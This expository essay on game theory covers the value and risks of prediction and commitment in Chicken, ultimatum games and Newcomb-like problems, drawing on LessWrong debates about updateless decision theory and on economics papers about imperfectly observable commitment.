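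Gilboa and Samet showed that the unbounded player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any alternative whatever automaton the bounded player uses. Roughly, it can experiment until it has worked out how the automaton behaves and then play the best reply for ever. Any payoff lost while experimenting disappears in a long-run average. But this strategy makes the unbounded player's eventual behaviour easy to foresee, and in some games the bounded player can exploit that to "blackmail" it.

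In repeated Chicken, for example, the bounded player picks a one-state machine that always goes straight. The unbounded player works this out and swerves from then on, getting 1 a round while the machine gets 5. Going straight too would be pointless because the machine can't react. A more flexible opponent might give in after enough crashes, so holding out against it could be worthwhile.

So the bounded player's limits work like the missing steering wheel. The important limit is that the player cannot revise its strategy once play has begun. A brilliant agent could in principle have the same limit if it bound itself firmly enough, and a slow-witted agent could lack it.

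The result is different in repeated zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The unbounded player can hold any finite automaton, connected or not, to its security level, the most that a player can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, a machine that cannot randomise must eventually fall into a pattern, and an opponent who has learned the pattern can win every round. The bounded player gains nothing from being predictable in these games, because its opponent's best reply is also the worst one for itself.

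### Can an agent simply use less of its power?

If extra predictive power does harm, an agent might decline to use it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Wei Dai argued about this in August 2009 on the discussion site LessWrong, in the comments on Yudkowsky's sketch of "timeless decision theory". An agent following this theory chooses as though it were setting the result of its computation everywhere that computation runs.

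One puzzle in the discussion concerned a prisoner's dilemma between two agents that run the same computation. They cooperate, because each knows that its own choice is also the other's. If one of them gains enough computing power to simulate the other and learn its move, its own choice no longer carries any information about the other's, and it does better by defecting. The weaker agent expects this and defects too, so one agent's improved prediction leaves both worse off.

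Yudkowsky accepted that moving second in logical order seemed to be a disadvantage, since it lets an opponent in Chicken throw out the steering wheel and win. But he argued that an agent can always use less computing power than it has, so a rational agent should never regret having more. If a theory implied such regret, he took that as a sign that something was wrong with it.

Dai replied that a timeless agent may not be free to use less computing power. Its decision to hold back might be correlated with its opponents' decisions, so that they hold back too and none of them gains an advantage. Or its opponents, unable to simulate it, might not trust that it is holding back. An agent that plainly lacks the computing power faces neither problem and seems to get the advantage of moving first by default. Dai asked why the theory should produce such "stupid winners".

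Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that it did. He thought computing power was a distraction, because decisions in simple games need very little of it, and an agent too weak to work through "I simulate you simulating me" could not use the theory. In his view the contest was over whose decision depends on whose. Both players want to be logically first, so he thought that probably neither would be. He also suggested that an agent need not give in to every threat it foresees.

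Dai's point about trust is hard to avoid in Chicken. The predictor gets only 1 because the other driver goes straight, expecting it to foresee this and swerve. If the predictor switches off its foresight in private, the other driver still expects it to swerve and still goes straight. The predictor can hope to get back to 2.5 only if the other driver sees it give up the ability, so "use less" is an adequate answer only for an agent whose restraint is visible.

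Another participant in the thread objected that being logically second looked bad only because people kept choosing examples where it was bad. In war, it helps to know what the enemy will do when the enemy doesn't know what you will do. Reaching an objective first in time can also be a great advantage, but that is a separate matter. A buyer and a seller who are both unsure of the fair price may each want the other to name a figure first. In practice the seller often does, perhaps because the seller usually knows more or has more at stake.

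Dai agreed and added rock-paper-scissors. The discussion then turned to a tournament in which programs would play that game with no source of randomness. Each program could read its opponent's code and would have exactly 100 million steps of computation. One proposal was to scramble a number repeatedly until time had almost run out, then use the result to pick a move. An opponent with the same number of steps could not compute the move and still have time to respond to it. Here the agent that finishes last has the advantage, and agents will use all the computation they have to avoid being predicted.

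### When the better predictor loses

The standard test of Yudkowsky's principle is "agent simulates predictor", a variant of Newcomb's problem posed by the philosopher Gary Drescher. The agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's program and find out what is in the closed box. Whatever it finds, taking the open box as well adds $1,000, so it takes both. The predictor cannot run the agent's program in full, but it can reason in general terms that such an agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent unable to simulate the predictor might have taken only the closed box and received $1 million.

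In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe Vladimir Slepnev's version, which is closer to Chicken. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither receives anything. One player is a human, and the other is an updateless agent that can simulate the human completely. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its present information.

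The human knows little about how the agent works, except that it is a very good predictor. So the human writes 9, reasoning that the agent will foresee this and write 1, and it does. Soares and Fallenstein remark, "It seems unsatisfactory that increased predictive power can harm an agent."

The prediction doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a discussion post on the same problem, narrows the range to 0–3 and considers only the numbers 1 and 2. Writing 1 always earns a dollar. Writing 2 earns two dollars if the predictor foresees it and nothing otherwise, so it earns more on average if the predictor is right more than half the time. The threshold is lower than the two-thirds in Chicken because a failed demand loses only the dollar that writing 1 would have earned.

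Commenters on that post disagreed about what the example shows. One argued that the human is also a perfect predictor, because the human correctly foresees the agent's reply, and that the agent loses because it only reacts. The post's author replied that the agent can foresee any action the human takes, while the human has only inferred how a good predictor will behave and would do badly against a poor one. Another commenter thought the human had in effect made a binding commitment, because once the agent knows that the human will write 9, it can rule out every smaller number, just as if the human had shown the paper and left the room.

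A third commenter gave the starker example of a car with a rock on its accelerator, which no intelligent driver can beat at Chicken. Others replied that a rock can't win because it has nothing to lose. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the human, who wants the money and gets most of it.

The human's advantage comes from understanding the agent's general habit of yielding, and this kind of understanding can require little computation. *Logical Time* makes a related point about logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. If an agent eventually settles into a reliable pattern in some situation, a predictor with much less computing power can learn the pattern from similar cases. The prediction can still be wrong, because only running the agent's own computation is certain to give the right answer. Even so, the agent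 with more computing power isn't necessarily the harder one to predict.

Formal versions of the problem give mixed results. In *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, one side has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms, which let it prove things the first cannot. Each can then, in a sense, know what the other will do. An updateless agent that acts on what it can prove takes one box for good reasons in one arrangement and both boxes in another.

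In a related discussion, somebody asked what would happen if the agent could also prove that relying on very long proofs would leave it with only $1,000. The reply was that the harm comes from acting on the long proof, not from finding it. An agent that could find the proof and then disregard it would get the million, but the versions of the theory available at the time gave it no way to do this. This reply makes Yudkowsky's "use less" more precise and shows that it lacked a principled way for the agent to decide which of its own conclusions to ignore.

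### Predicting replies instead of actions

So far the predictor has forecast what the other side will do and adapted to it. It could also make the forecast a leader needs, which is how the other side would respond to the predictor's own commitment.

In the earlier example, one driver (the predictor) learns on Sunday that the other plans to throw out its steering wheel on Monday. If the other driver would abandon the plan on seeing a car that cannot turn, the predictor should throw out its own wheel on Sunday night and get 5. If the other driver would go ahead regardless, doing so leads to a crash. If *r* is the probability that the other driver would give way, committing first has an expected payoff of 10*r* − 5. Yielding has a payoff of 1, so the predictor should commit if *r* is above 60%. The forecast that the other driver will go straight is the same in both cases, so the predictor also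 has to know what the plan depends on.

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) shows learning programs gaining the lead in roughly this way. When two naive learners play Chicken, each adjusts only to what its opponent currently does, and one ends up always going straight while the other always yields. The paper also tests "opponent-aware" learners, which account for how their own changes will affect what the opponent learns next. In two examples, one learner kept going straight most of the time and got the other to yield almost always. In both, the winner had the higher setting for how strongly it expected its opponent to adapt. The paper likens the strategy to throwing the steering wheel out the window.

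These two illustrative runs used simple programs, so they show that the strategy can work but not how often it would. They do support a distinction that the paradox of omniscience leaves out, between knowing what a person will do and knowing what would make them back down. Brams's superior being knows what the person will do and uses this only to reply. If it also knew what would make the person back down, it might be able to lead.

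### Where prediction pays

If an agent does simply reply, the effect of prediction depends on the game and on whether the other side knows it is being predicted. The figures below are for perfect prediction of the other player's actual choice, even when that choice is random.

| Game | Payoff without prediction | Payoff if the other side doesn't know | Payoff if the other side knows |
|---|---|---|---|
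| Rock-paper-scissors | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two friends and two cafés | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Price competition | 32 | 32 | 33.2 |
| Chicken | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Quantity competition | 16 | 16 | 9 |

Predicting the other side in secret never hurts the predictor in these games, because the other side plays as before and the predictor only gains information. But if the other side knows it is being predicted, it changes what it does. In Chicken and in quantity competition, it takes the leader's aggressive action, which leaves the predictor worse off than if it could not predict at all.

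In rock-paper-scissors, no such action exists. The same is true of zero-sum games generally, so foresight never hurts there, even when the opponent knows about it. For the same reason, it usually helps in war, to the extent that war is a pure contest. It also helps in haggling when the first offer reveals information about the price. When the main danger is a failure to coordinate, as with the cafés, prediction helps both sides. Jordan gives another example, in which each player tries to do what is best for the others and everyone ends up worse off. An omniscient player could not make that mistake.

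In price competition, a firm that knows its rival can predict its price sets a higher one, as a price leader does. The predictor gains 1.2, although it learns nothing that would have changed its behaviour in the simultaneous game. In quantity competition, a firm that knows it is being predicted produces more, and the predictor would give up to 7 of its 16 in profit to keep that firm from believing that it can predict.

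## Can refusing to yield make an earlier commitment worthless?

The predictor in Chicken loses by giving in, as does a driver who sees the other driver throw out their steering wheel. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* says that a threat works on a narrow consequentialist unless the victim has credibly committed, before the threat arrives, to not giving in. But then agents have to rush to commit to refusing as well.

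Yudkowsky disagreed in a comment on the post. He thought commitment races occur only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet somebody who seems committed. A sensible agent can respond to a demand in a way that leaves the other side no better off for having made it, and the other side can't escape this by committing earlier.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Yudkowsky's example is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about the money still on offer will accept even $1, because $1 is better than nothing. A proposer who knows this will demand $9.

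Suppose the responder considers $5 each to be fair. Rejecting every offer below $5 would remove the incentive to demand more, but the responder would get nothing from anyone who demanded more anyway. Yudkowsky's rule is to reject only as often as necessary to remove that incentive. If the proposer demands *D* dollars, where *D* is more than 5, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/*D*. The proposer's expected payoff is then just under $5, which is less than the proposer would get by demanding $5. The figures below leave out this small margin.

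| Proposer demands | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Expected loss to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

The proposer expects about $5 in every row, so the responder bears nearly all of the loss. Compared with always accepting, the rule costs the responder an average of 67 cents when the proposer demands $6 and 44 cents when the proposer demands $9.

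Samin's *How to Give in to Threats Without Incentivizing Them* traces the rule to Yudkowsky's *planecrash*, a work of fiction in which children learn it by splitting 12 "jellychips". The margin matters because at exactly 5/*D* the proposer would do equally well by demanding more. In the fictional version, the margin also widens as the demand grows, so bigger demands earn the proposer slightly less.

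Other rules would also deter unfair demands. One reader of Samin's post suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share on offer. The proposer would still do best by offering an even split, but the responder would accept an offer of $4 only 40% of the time instead of 83%. As Samin replied, a responder who follows Yudkowsky's rule accepts as often as possible without making unfair demands profitable.

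The rule also depends on a rejection being final. Suppose a proposer can demand $9 and, if the responder refuses, fall back on an even split. The responder accepts the first demand 56% of the time, so the proposer averages about $7.20 and the responder about $2.80. Samin suggests turning down every opening offer, haggling until the other side stops improving its offer, and applying the lottery only to the last one. Another reader pointed out that people sometimes improve an offer because they have learned something new about what the goods are worth. Refusing to reopen talks means missing those deals, but a responder who is willing to reopen them may be unable to tell whether a better offer reflects new information or is a tactic.

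### Refusal in Chicken

In Chicken, a natural fair outcome is 3 each. The drivers get this if both swerve, and they average it if they toss a coin to decide who goes straight. Suppose one driver has committed to going straight and the other swerves with probability *s*. The committed driver expects 5*s* − 5(1 − *s*), or 10*s* − 5, which equals 3 when *s* is 80%. So if the other driver swerves slightly less than 80% of the time, the first gains nothing by committing.

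But the refuser does worse than if it had swerved whenever an opponent commits anyway. Its expected payoff is then 6*s* − 5, or −0.2 when *s* is 80%, which is 1.2 less than the 1 it would get by always swerving.

Whether refusing at random is better than yielding depends on how many opponents it deters. If a fraction *d* of the opponents who would commit against a driver known to yield would settle for 3 each when facing a refuser, the refuser expects 3*d* − 0.2(1 − *d*) against this group. This beats the yielding driver's 1 if *d* is above 37.5%. A driver who never swerves for a committed opponent gets −5 instead of −0.2 when deterrence fails, so *d* must be above 75% for that policy to beat yielding. Refusing at random is therefore worthwhile in many situations where refusing outright is not.

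The 80% figure assumes that an opponent who refrains from committing gets 3. If the alternative is instead the simultaneous game, which is worth 2.5, an opponent who expects 3 from committing will still commit. To deter the opponent, the refuser would have to swerve less than 75% of the time, which raises the refuser's loss when deterrence fails to at least 1.5.

The worse a crash is, the less often the refuser needs to risk one. In Samin's version of Chicken, a crash is worth −100, the fair payoff is 2, and a driver who gets away with going straight receives 5, so the refuser can swerve 97% of the time. In the version used here, making a crash worth −500 instead of −5 to both drivers lets the refuser swerve up to 99.6% of the time, and the loss from failed deterrence rises only from 1.2 to just under 2.

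However, the refuser has to know how much the other driver minds crashing. If the refuser swerves 99.6% of the time but the other driver loses only 50 in a crash, that driver still gains about 4.8 on average by committing, so the refusal doesn't deter the commitment. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in at all, which is much riskier than the lottery.

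### Parfit's island

The philosopher Derek Parfit had examined a stricter form of refusal in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He distinguished threats from warnings. In both, I say that I will do something that would be worse for you unless you do as I ask, but it is only a threat if doing it would also be worse for me. A reader of Samin's post used a similar distinction to explain why it would be a mistake to ignore a bank that says it will repossess your house unless you pay the mortgage. Repossessing the house doesn't hurt the bank, so the bank has a reason to do it whatever your policy is.

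Parfit imagined people who cannot deceive each other about their dispositions and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. Someone in such a group gains by becoming a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out threats. Because everybody believes these threats, a threat-fulfiller can claim the largest share of any joint benefit, or even enslave the others by threatening to destroy everyone. Parfit's answer was to become a "threat-ignorer", who never gives in, even when giving in would be better. A threat-fulfiller would not threaten a threat-ignorer, because the threat would fail and carrying it out would harm the threat-fulfiller.

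In Parfit's example, two people share a desert island. One is a threat-fulfiller who has a bomb that could blow up the island, and who threatens to set it off unless the other works as a slave. The slave then becomes a threat-ignorer. The bomb's owner can see this, so further threats would be pointless and the slavery ends. Parfit thought the slave's change of disposition was rational because it brought a great and nearly certain benefit at a small risk.

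Then, by bad luck, the owner of the bomb forgets for a moment and threatens to blow up the island unless the former slave hands over a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit denied that this refusal was rational, even though it followed from a disposition that had been rational to acquire. The former slave knew that refusing would be disastrous for both and better for nobody. In Parfit's view, a good reason to make yourself believe that an act is rational doesn't make the act rational.

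Yudkowsky's position implies the opposite, because he evaluates the policy as a whole and accepts the unlucky case as a consequence of it. An agent that agrees with Parfit and remains free to reconsider will hand over the coconut, so anyone who can foresee this has no reason not to threaten it. Parfit accepted this and concluded that people in his imagined group would have to change their beliefs about rationality before others would believe that they would ignore threats.

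Deciding by lottery whether to refuse would have made the accident much less likely to kill them. Suppose the bomb's owner values the coconut at 1 and avoiding the explosion at a million. Refusing slightly more than one time in a million would make the demand unprofitable, so the former slave could hand over the coconut almost every time. But when the lottery comes up "refuse", the former slave faces the same choice as before, and Parfit's objection still applies.

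### Opponents who are not deterred

Refusing to yield can influence only those who take the refusal into account. Samin advises treating even a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, and applying the same lottery to it. People will throw fewer stones at an agent that responds only to what a threatener does and ignores how the threatener works inside. One commenter objected that a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the car should obviously swerve. But if agents give way to boulders and resist other agents, agents gain by making themselves look like boulders.

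Samin replied that a driver should swerve for a boulder that fell by itself, but not for one that somebody set rolling, or turned themselves into, to make drivers swerve. Another commenter said that the real opponent is anybody who gains from sending the boulder. A company may do something similar when it has complaints handled by staff who can't authorize refunds. Asking where the boulder came from answers the puzzle in principle, but a driver with two seconds to react may not know.

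Refusing to yield to committed drivers can still be better than always yielding, even if the refuser sometimes mistakes a mechanical failure for a commitment. Suppose one driver in ten has jammed steering and cannot swerve, and nobody can tell a jammed car from a committed one. If refusal deters the other nine from committing, the refuser gets 3 against each of them and −0.2 against the jammed car, an average of 2.68. A driver who always yields gets 1 every time, because every driver who can swerve commits not to.

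The minimal penalty can also fail to deter commitment when some drivers always yield, because an opponent may have to decide whether to commit before it knows which kind of driver it will meet. If one driver in ten always yields and the other nine swerve just under 80% of the time, committing earns 5 against the first and about 3 against the rest. The average is 3.2, which is more than the fair 3. To deter commitment, the refusers would have to swerve less than 78% of the time. If half of all drivers always yield, the refusers must swerve less than 60% of the time, and at that limit a refuser expects −1.4 against a committed opponent. If more than 80% always yield, committing earns more than 3 on average even when the rest never swerve.

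Kokotajlo described the same dependence more generally. Brinkmanship is tempting to an agent confident that the others are narrow consequentialists. If it expects many of them to resist, it should also expect damaging fights, and the others may even unite against it. He agreed with Yudkowsky that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle demands gracefully, but he was not confident that the AI systems people build would be like that. Their designers might use a standard theory of best response, or the systems might learn it from their environment early in their development and start racing to commit before they outgrew it.

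DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, makes a more basic objection. A "Fair Policy" of making fair demands and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness solves the problem only if nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining adopt it, or if the other agent chooses its own policy as a best response to the refuser's. DiGiovanni finds neither assumption plausible. The refuser declines to adapt to what the other side has done because adapting would invite exploitation. The other side may reason the same way and make an unconditional demand, expecting most agents to comply.

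Such an opponent may have made a reasonable bet on meeting somebody who yields and met a refuser instead. A commenter on Samin's post pointed out that the threatener and the target each want a strategy that does not depend on the other's. The target wants this so that threatening it is pointless, and the threatener wants it so that resisting is pointless.

Some things may break the tie. Targets can cooperate with each other against threateners, for instance, although the commenter thought other factors could favour the threateners. DiGiovanni expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, because a wider range of agents will accept them, and expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. But DiGiovanni objects to treating this as guaranteed, because some agents might have unusual values or be very confident that others will back down.

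### Two ideas of fairness

The rule also requires an idea of what is fair. An equal split is an obvious candidate in games where both sides are in the same position. But games where the sides differ can have several outcomes that each look fair, as DiGiovanni pointed out in reply to Yudkowsky.

Kokotajlo's two warring AIs disagreed over the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which can divide the same gains differently. Suppose two agents can split $10, but the second has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each of them $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. That maximum is $10 for the first agent and $5 for the second, so the first gets $6.67 and the second $3.33. Each agent can defend the formula that favours it without wanting to bully the other.

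If both agents punish departures from their own formulas as harshly as Kokotajlo's AIs do, they fight. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the second agent accepts a demand for $6.67 just under 75% of the time. The first agent then expects about $5 and the second about $2.50, so together they lose about $2.50 of the $10 on average. This is much better than fighting, and it supports Samin's claim that the rule lets agents with very different ideas of fairness cooperate most of the time.

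But the rule does little to bring their ideas closer. The first agent expects almost exactly $5 whether it demands $5 or $6.67, so if it sincerely believes in the larger share, it loses almost nothing by insisting. The second agent bears the loss, since it would have received $3.33 by accepting. A wider margin would give the first agent a stronger reason to compromise, but the second would lose more while the disagreement lasts.

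Agents might instead revise their ideas of fairness when others keep rejecting their offers. One of Samin's commenters worried that this would make them exploitable again, since an opponent could reject fair offers to teach them to expect less. But the commenter also saw a danger in never adjusting, because real negotiations involve many more choices than dividing a sum of money, and the lottery could easily be almost as wasteful there as never giving in. Samin replied that it might make sense for children to adjust when playing with other children, but that an adult dealing with aliens probably should not, and certainly not towards an unequal split.

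### Applying the rule one level up

The researcher Martín Soto argued in the same discussion that an opponent can apply Yudkowsky's reasoning to the idea of fairness. Suppose Bob considers $5 each fair and follows Yudkowsky's rule, while Alice considers $7 for her and $3 for him fair. She adopts a policy of checking what Bob considers fair and punishing him if his view differs from hers. If he insists on an even split, she accepts it just under 60% of the time, so he gets slightly less than $3 on average. He would do slightly better by adopting her idea of fairness and taking $3 for certain.

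Alice is refusing to accept Bob's policy, just as Bob's policy is to refuse unfair demands. If her refusal should persuade him to yield, it is hard to see why his shouldn't persuade her. Bob could punish her for punishing his idea of fairness, and she could then retaliate. Soto saw a general conflict between shaping the other side's incentives, which works if the other side will adapt, and adapting to the other side, which is wiser if it won't.

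Yudkowsky answered that superintelligences would not play a game in which each picks a level of sophistication and whoever picks the higher level gets $9. He expected sufficiently smart agents to behave so that, once both sides reach a certain minimum of sophistication, neither gains anything from more. If an opponent foolishly played by levels anyway, such an agent could refuse every offer below $9, whatever level the opponent picked.

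Soto agreed that a superintelligence could behave like this, and that if most did, they might avoid wasteful conflict, but he asked why this was likely. The principle that sophistication should earn no reward is an idea of fairness, applied to policies instead of shares, and agents may disagree about it as they do about how to divide money. A young superintelligence that believed most others were simulating it and adapting to it would have a reason to be stubborn, and if it then met an agent that firmly refused to yield, both would lose.

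Yudkowsky's answer describes a stable situation, in which nearly everybody refuses to reward unfair demands and an agent that makes them does slightly worse than its neighbours. But a population in which nearly everybody yields is also hard to change, because the first agents to refuse crash into committed opponents without deterring many of them. More intelligence would help an agent recognise which situation it was in, but would not by itself ensure that agents reasoning separately all expected the same one.

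### Choosing before one knows

The ultimatum rule is also far from a general theory of decision-making. Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, said he did not know how to generalise, even informally, what Yudkowsky would do in one game. He thought there might be no clean solution, and that clever agents might just try to win the races with whatever tricks they could find. Yudkowsky accepted that there was a structural problem he did not know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties that a solution would need.

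Updatelessness is the most general form of refusal so far. Soto illustrates it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, a stranger asks you for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands tails, the stranger pays you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying loses you $100. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying has an expected value of $450, which is half of $1,000 minus half of $100. An updateless agent pays on heads because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned how the coin had landed.

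A driver facing a car with no steering wheel is like someone who has seen heads. Swerving is better now, but a policy of sometimes refusing may have been better before the driver knew what the other would do. If so, an updateless driver refuses without having bound itself beforehand. Samin similarly argues that an agent that receives a demand can give the response it would have been wise to settle on in advance, so the other side may gain nothing by committing earlier.

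But an updateless agent does not always refuse to yield. In the calculation for Chicken, refusing at random was worthwhile only if it deterred more than 37.5% of the opponents who would commit against a yielding driver. An updateless driver who initially expects it to deter only 20% of them will plan to yield, and will stick to that plan as firmly as it would to a plan to refuse. Kokotajlo observed that an updateless agent can be both a bully and a coward, since it makes demands on agents it initially expects to give in, and gives in to demands it initially expects to be in place already.

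### Firmness and learning

Soto describes a trade-off between learning and strategic firmness. An agent that acts on what it learns about an opponent can choose the best response and avoid a crash, but an opponent that knows this can steer it, as the other driver steered the predictor. The agent can prevent this by ignoring the information when it decides, but then it has to rely on what it already believed.

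An agent can acquire such information without looking at the opponent. Thinking about what the opponent is likely to do amounts to a rough simulation of it, and even basic game theory may be enough to show that it has probably committed. An agent worried about this might decide to be aggressive after a few seconds of thought, before it understood the situation. Soto argues that the opponent could still influence an agent that learned everything first and then chose which facts to use, because that choice would depend on everything the agent had learned. If the choice did not depend on the new information, the agent would again be relying on its initial beliefs.

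In another comment, Yudkowsky said that he didn't see updatelessness as a refusal to learn or a fear of information. For an updateless agent, learning means reacting to news as its past self would have wanted. It can therefore find out that the other driver has committed and still carry out its policy. In his view, such an agent should never need to stay ignorant unless somebody is willing to take a loss to punish it for having learned something.

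Soto agreed, and admitted that he had somewhat caricatured updateless agents by describing them as scared of information. He had meant a trade-off about which information an agent should let affect its actions. No rule settles this for every set of initial beliefs, so agents that start with different beliefs may adopt policies that clash.

This narrows the disagreement considerably. Yudkowsky's answer removes the incentive to avoid learning. It also addresses the problem in "agent simulates predictor", where the agent had no principled way to disregard a conclusion that would hurt it. An updateless agent disregards a conclusion if doing so looked best from its initial point of view. The remaining difficulty is that this initial point of view may be poor, and other agents may start from a different one.

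DiGiovanni shows that two updateless drivers can crash in Chicken. Neither lets its choice depend on what the other has decided, so they are playing the simultaneous game again. Going straight is the better choice for a driver who thinks the other is less than 25% likely to do the same. If both start with an estimate of 10%, both go straight and crash, even though each followed the policy that looked best to it.

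In a more flexible version, an agent asks what a wiser past self would have wanted to commit to. This helps an agent that overlooked something simple, such as a second formula for a fair split. DiGiovanni accepts this but argues that the larger problem remains, because wiser past selves would also want to avoid giving in to pressure and might still expect different things of each other.

One commenter on Soto's essay proposed a compromise in which agents would let their choices depend on anything they worked out by reasoning, but not on what they observed. Thinking carefully could then never lead an agent to regret its own policy. Soto doubted that the compromise would hold, because an agent that expected others to follow it might gain by committing before reasoning about them.

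It is also unclear whether competition would favour firm agents over agents that adapt to their opponents, and Soto leaves the question open. Soto compares firm agents to gamblers who maximise their expected winnings by staking everything on favourable bets. These gamblers win a great deal when their beliefs are right, but gamblers who stake less tend to last longer. Adaptive agents similarly avoid ruinous fights, though they may lose most of what they have to opponents who know they will give in.

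## Does a commitment keep its value if the other side cannot see it or will not look?

A driver may refuse to give way because itSaw the other driver's commitment and disregarded it, or because it never noticed the commitment. If a driver secretly throws out its steering wheel, its opponent still goes straight a quarter of the time, as in the symmetric equilibrium. The committed driver's expected payoff is then 2.5, the same as with no commitment. If the opponent notices the missing wheel with probability *v*, and always swerves when it does, the expected payoff is 2.5 + 2.5*v*.

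By this calculation, the value of committing first rises steadily with the chance that the other side sees the commitment. But game theorists have found cases where a tiny error in what the other side sees seems to destroy the whole advantage.

### A signal that is almost always right

Most models of commitment assume that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separated these assumptions and found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage. His example is a game with the payoffs below, with the leader's payoff listed first. The labels describe the players as two firms, a leader that can expand its output and a follower that can yield by cutting its own.

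| | Follower yields | Follower holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expands** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader holds** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

For the leader, this is the earlier Up–Down game with 3 added to every payoff. If both choose at once, both hold and each gets 4. If the leader can visibly commit to expanding, the follower yields and the leader gets 5.

Now suppose the follower sees a signal that is right 99% of the time. An arrangement in which the leader expands and the follower yields is not stable. If the follower is sure that the leader will expand, it will treat any signal of "hold" as an error and yield anyway. The leader can then hold and get 6 instead of 5. The follower can foresee this, so it can't be sure that the leader will expand. If neither side randomizes, the only stable outcome is that the leader holds and the follower holds whatever the signal, which gives the leader 4. The same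 reasoning applies to a signal that is right 99.999% of the time.

Bagwell's general result is that noise in the follower's view of the leader's move leaves a game with the same pure-strategy equilibria (those without randomising) as if the players moved simultaneously, provided the follower has a single best reply to each action. This harms the leader less in Chicken, because the leader going straight while the follower swerves is already an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, so noise doesn't remove it. But the reverse equilibrium also survives. A follower convinced that the leader will swerve can see the leader throw out the steering wheel, dismiss it as a misperception and go straight, so moving first no longer guarantees that the leader wins.

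### Recovering the advantage

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies. They showed that when the noise is small, his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation.

With a signal that is 99% accurate, the leader in this equilibrium expands 99% of the time and holds 1% of the time. A "hold" signal is therefore as likely to be wrong as right, which leaves the follower indifferent about how to respond. The follower always yields after an "expand" signal and yields after 49% of "hold" signals, which makes the leader indifferent between expanding and holding. The leader averages 4.99, almost the full 5.

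| Accuracy of the signal | How often the leader expands | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5.00 |
| 99% | 99% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 4.88 |
| 80% | 80% | 4.67 |
| 75% | 25–75% | 4.50 |

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of Bagwell's example and found three when the signal is 99% accurate: Bagwell's equilibrium, one in which the leader frequently expands, and a mixed equilibrium in which the leader rarely expands. The equilibrium with frequent expansion does not exist when accuracy is between 25% and 75%.

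This leaves open which equilibrium the players would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the equilibrium favouring the leader. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, Oechssler and Schlag examined how players might learn or evolve, and almost all the processes they considered led to the outcome of simultaneous play. For games with more players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) proved in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that small noise approximately preserves at least one of the outcomes possible with perfect observation, unless the payoffs happen to coincide in special ways. The advantage of committing first can therefore survive noise, though these results don't guarantee that it will.

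### Paying to look

A follower may also have to spend money or effort to find out what the leader has done. Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, studied a follower who sees the leader's action perfectly if it pays a fee and sees nothing otherwise. In any pure-strategy equilibrium, the follower already knows what the leader will do, so it won't pay even a tiny fee. The leader knows this and acts as it would if both moved simultaneously.

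Here too, a mixed equilibrium can restore the advantage. Suppose looking reduces the follower's payoff by 0.01 in Bagwell's example. The leader expands 99% of the time, and the follower looks half the time and otherwise yields without looking. If the leader expands, it gets 5. If it holds, it gets 6 when the follower doesn't look and 4 when it does, which also averages 5. The follower gains 0.01 by not looking, but 1% of the time the leader holds, and the follower would have earned 1 more by holding too. The follower's expected gain and loss from not looking are equal, and the leader keeps its full advantage. This works for any reduction up to 0.5.

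Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain the results on both noise and fees by arguing that, when a follower is free to ignore the leader's move, committing helps the leader only if the follower has something to learn by looking. Bagwell's and Várdy's negative results assume that the follower is certain of the leader's behaviour before seeing it. In practice, a follower usually has some doubt about the leader's goals, beliefs or rationality. Maggi had shown that private information of this kind can restore the advantage even without mixed strategies. For example, a firm that doesn't know its rival's costs has a reason to look at how much the rival produces.

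*The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) finds that commitment in a contest over a prize loses all its value if the follower can pay to see only how much effort the leader has made, and not how effective that effort was. In a tournament, by contrast, commitment keeps its value if the cost of looking is low enough. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) lets the follower buy a more or less precise signal, and finds a mixed equilibrium in which the leader earns more than it would with perfect observation.

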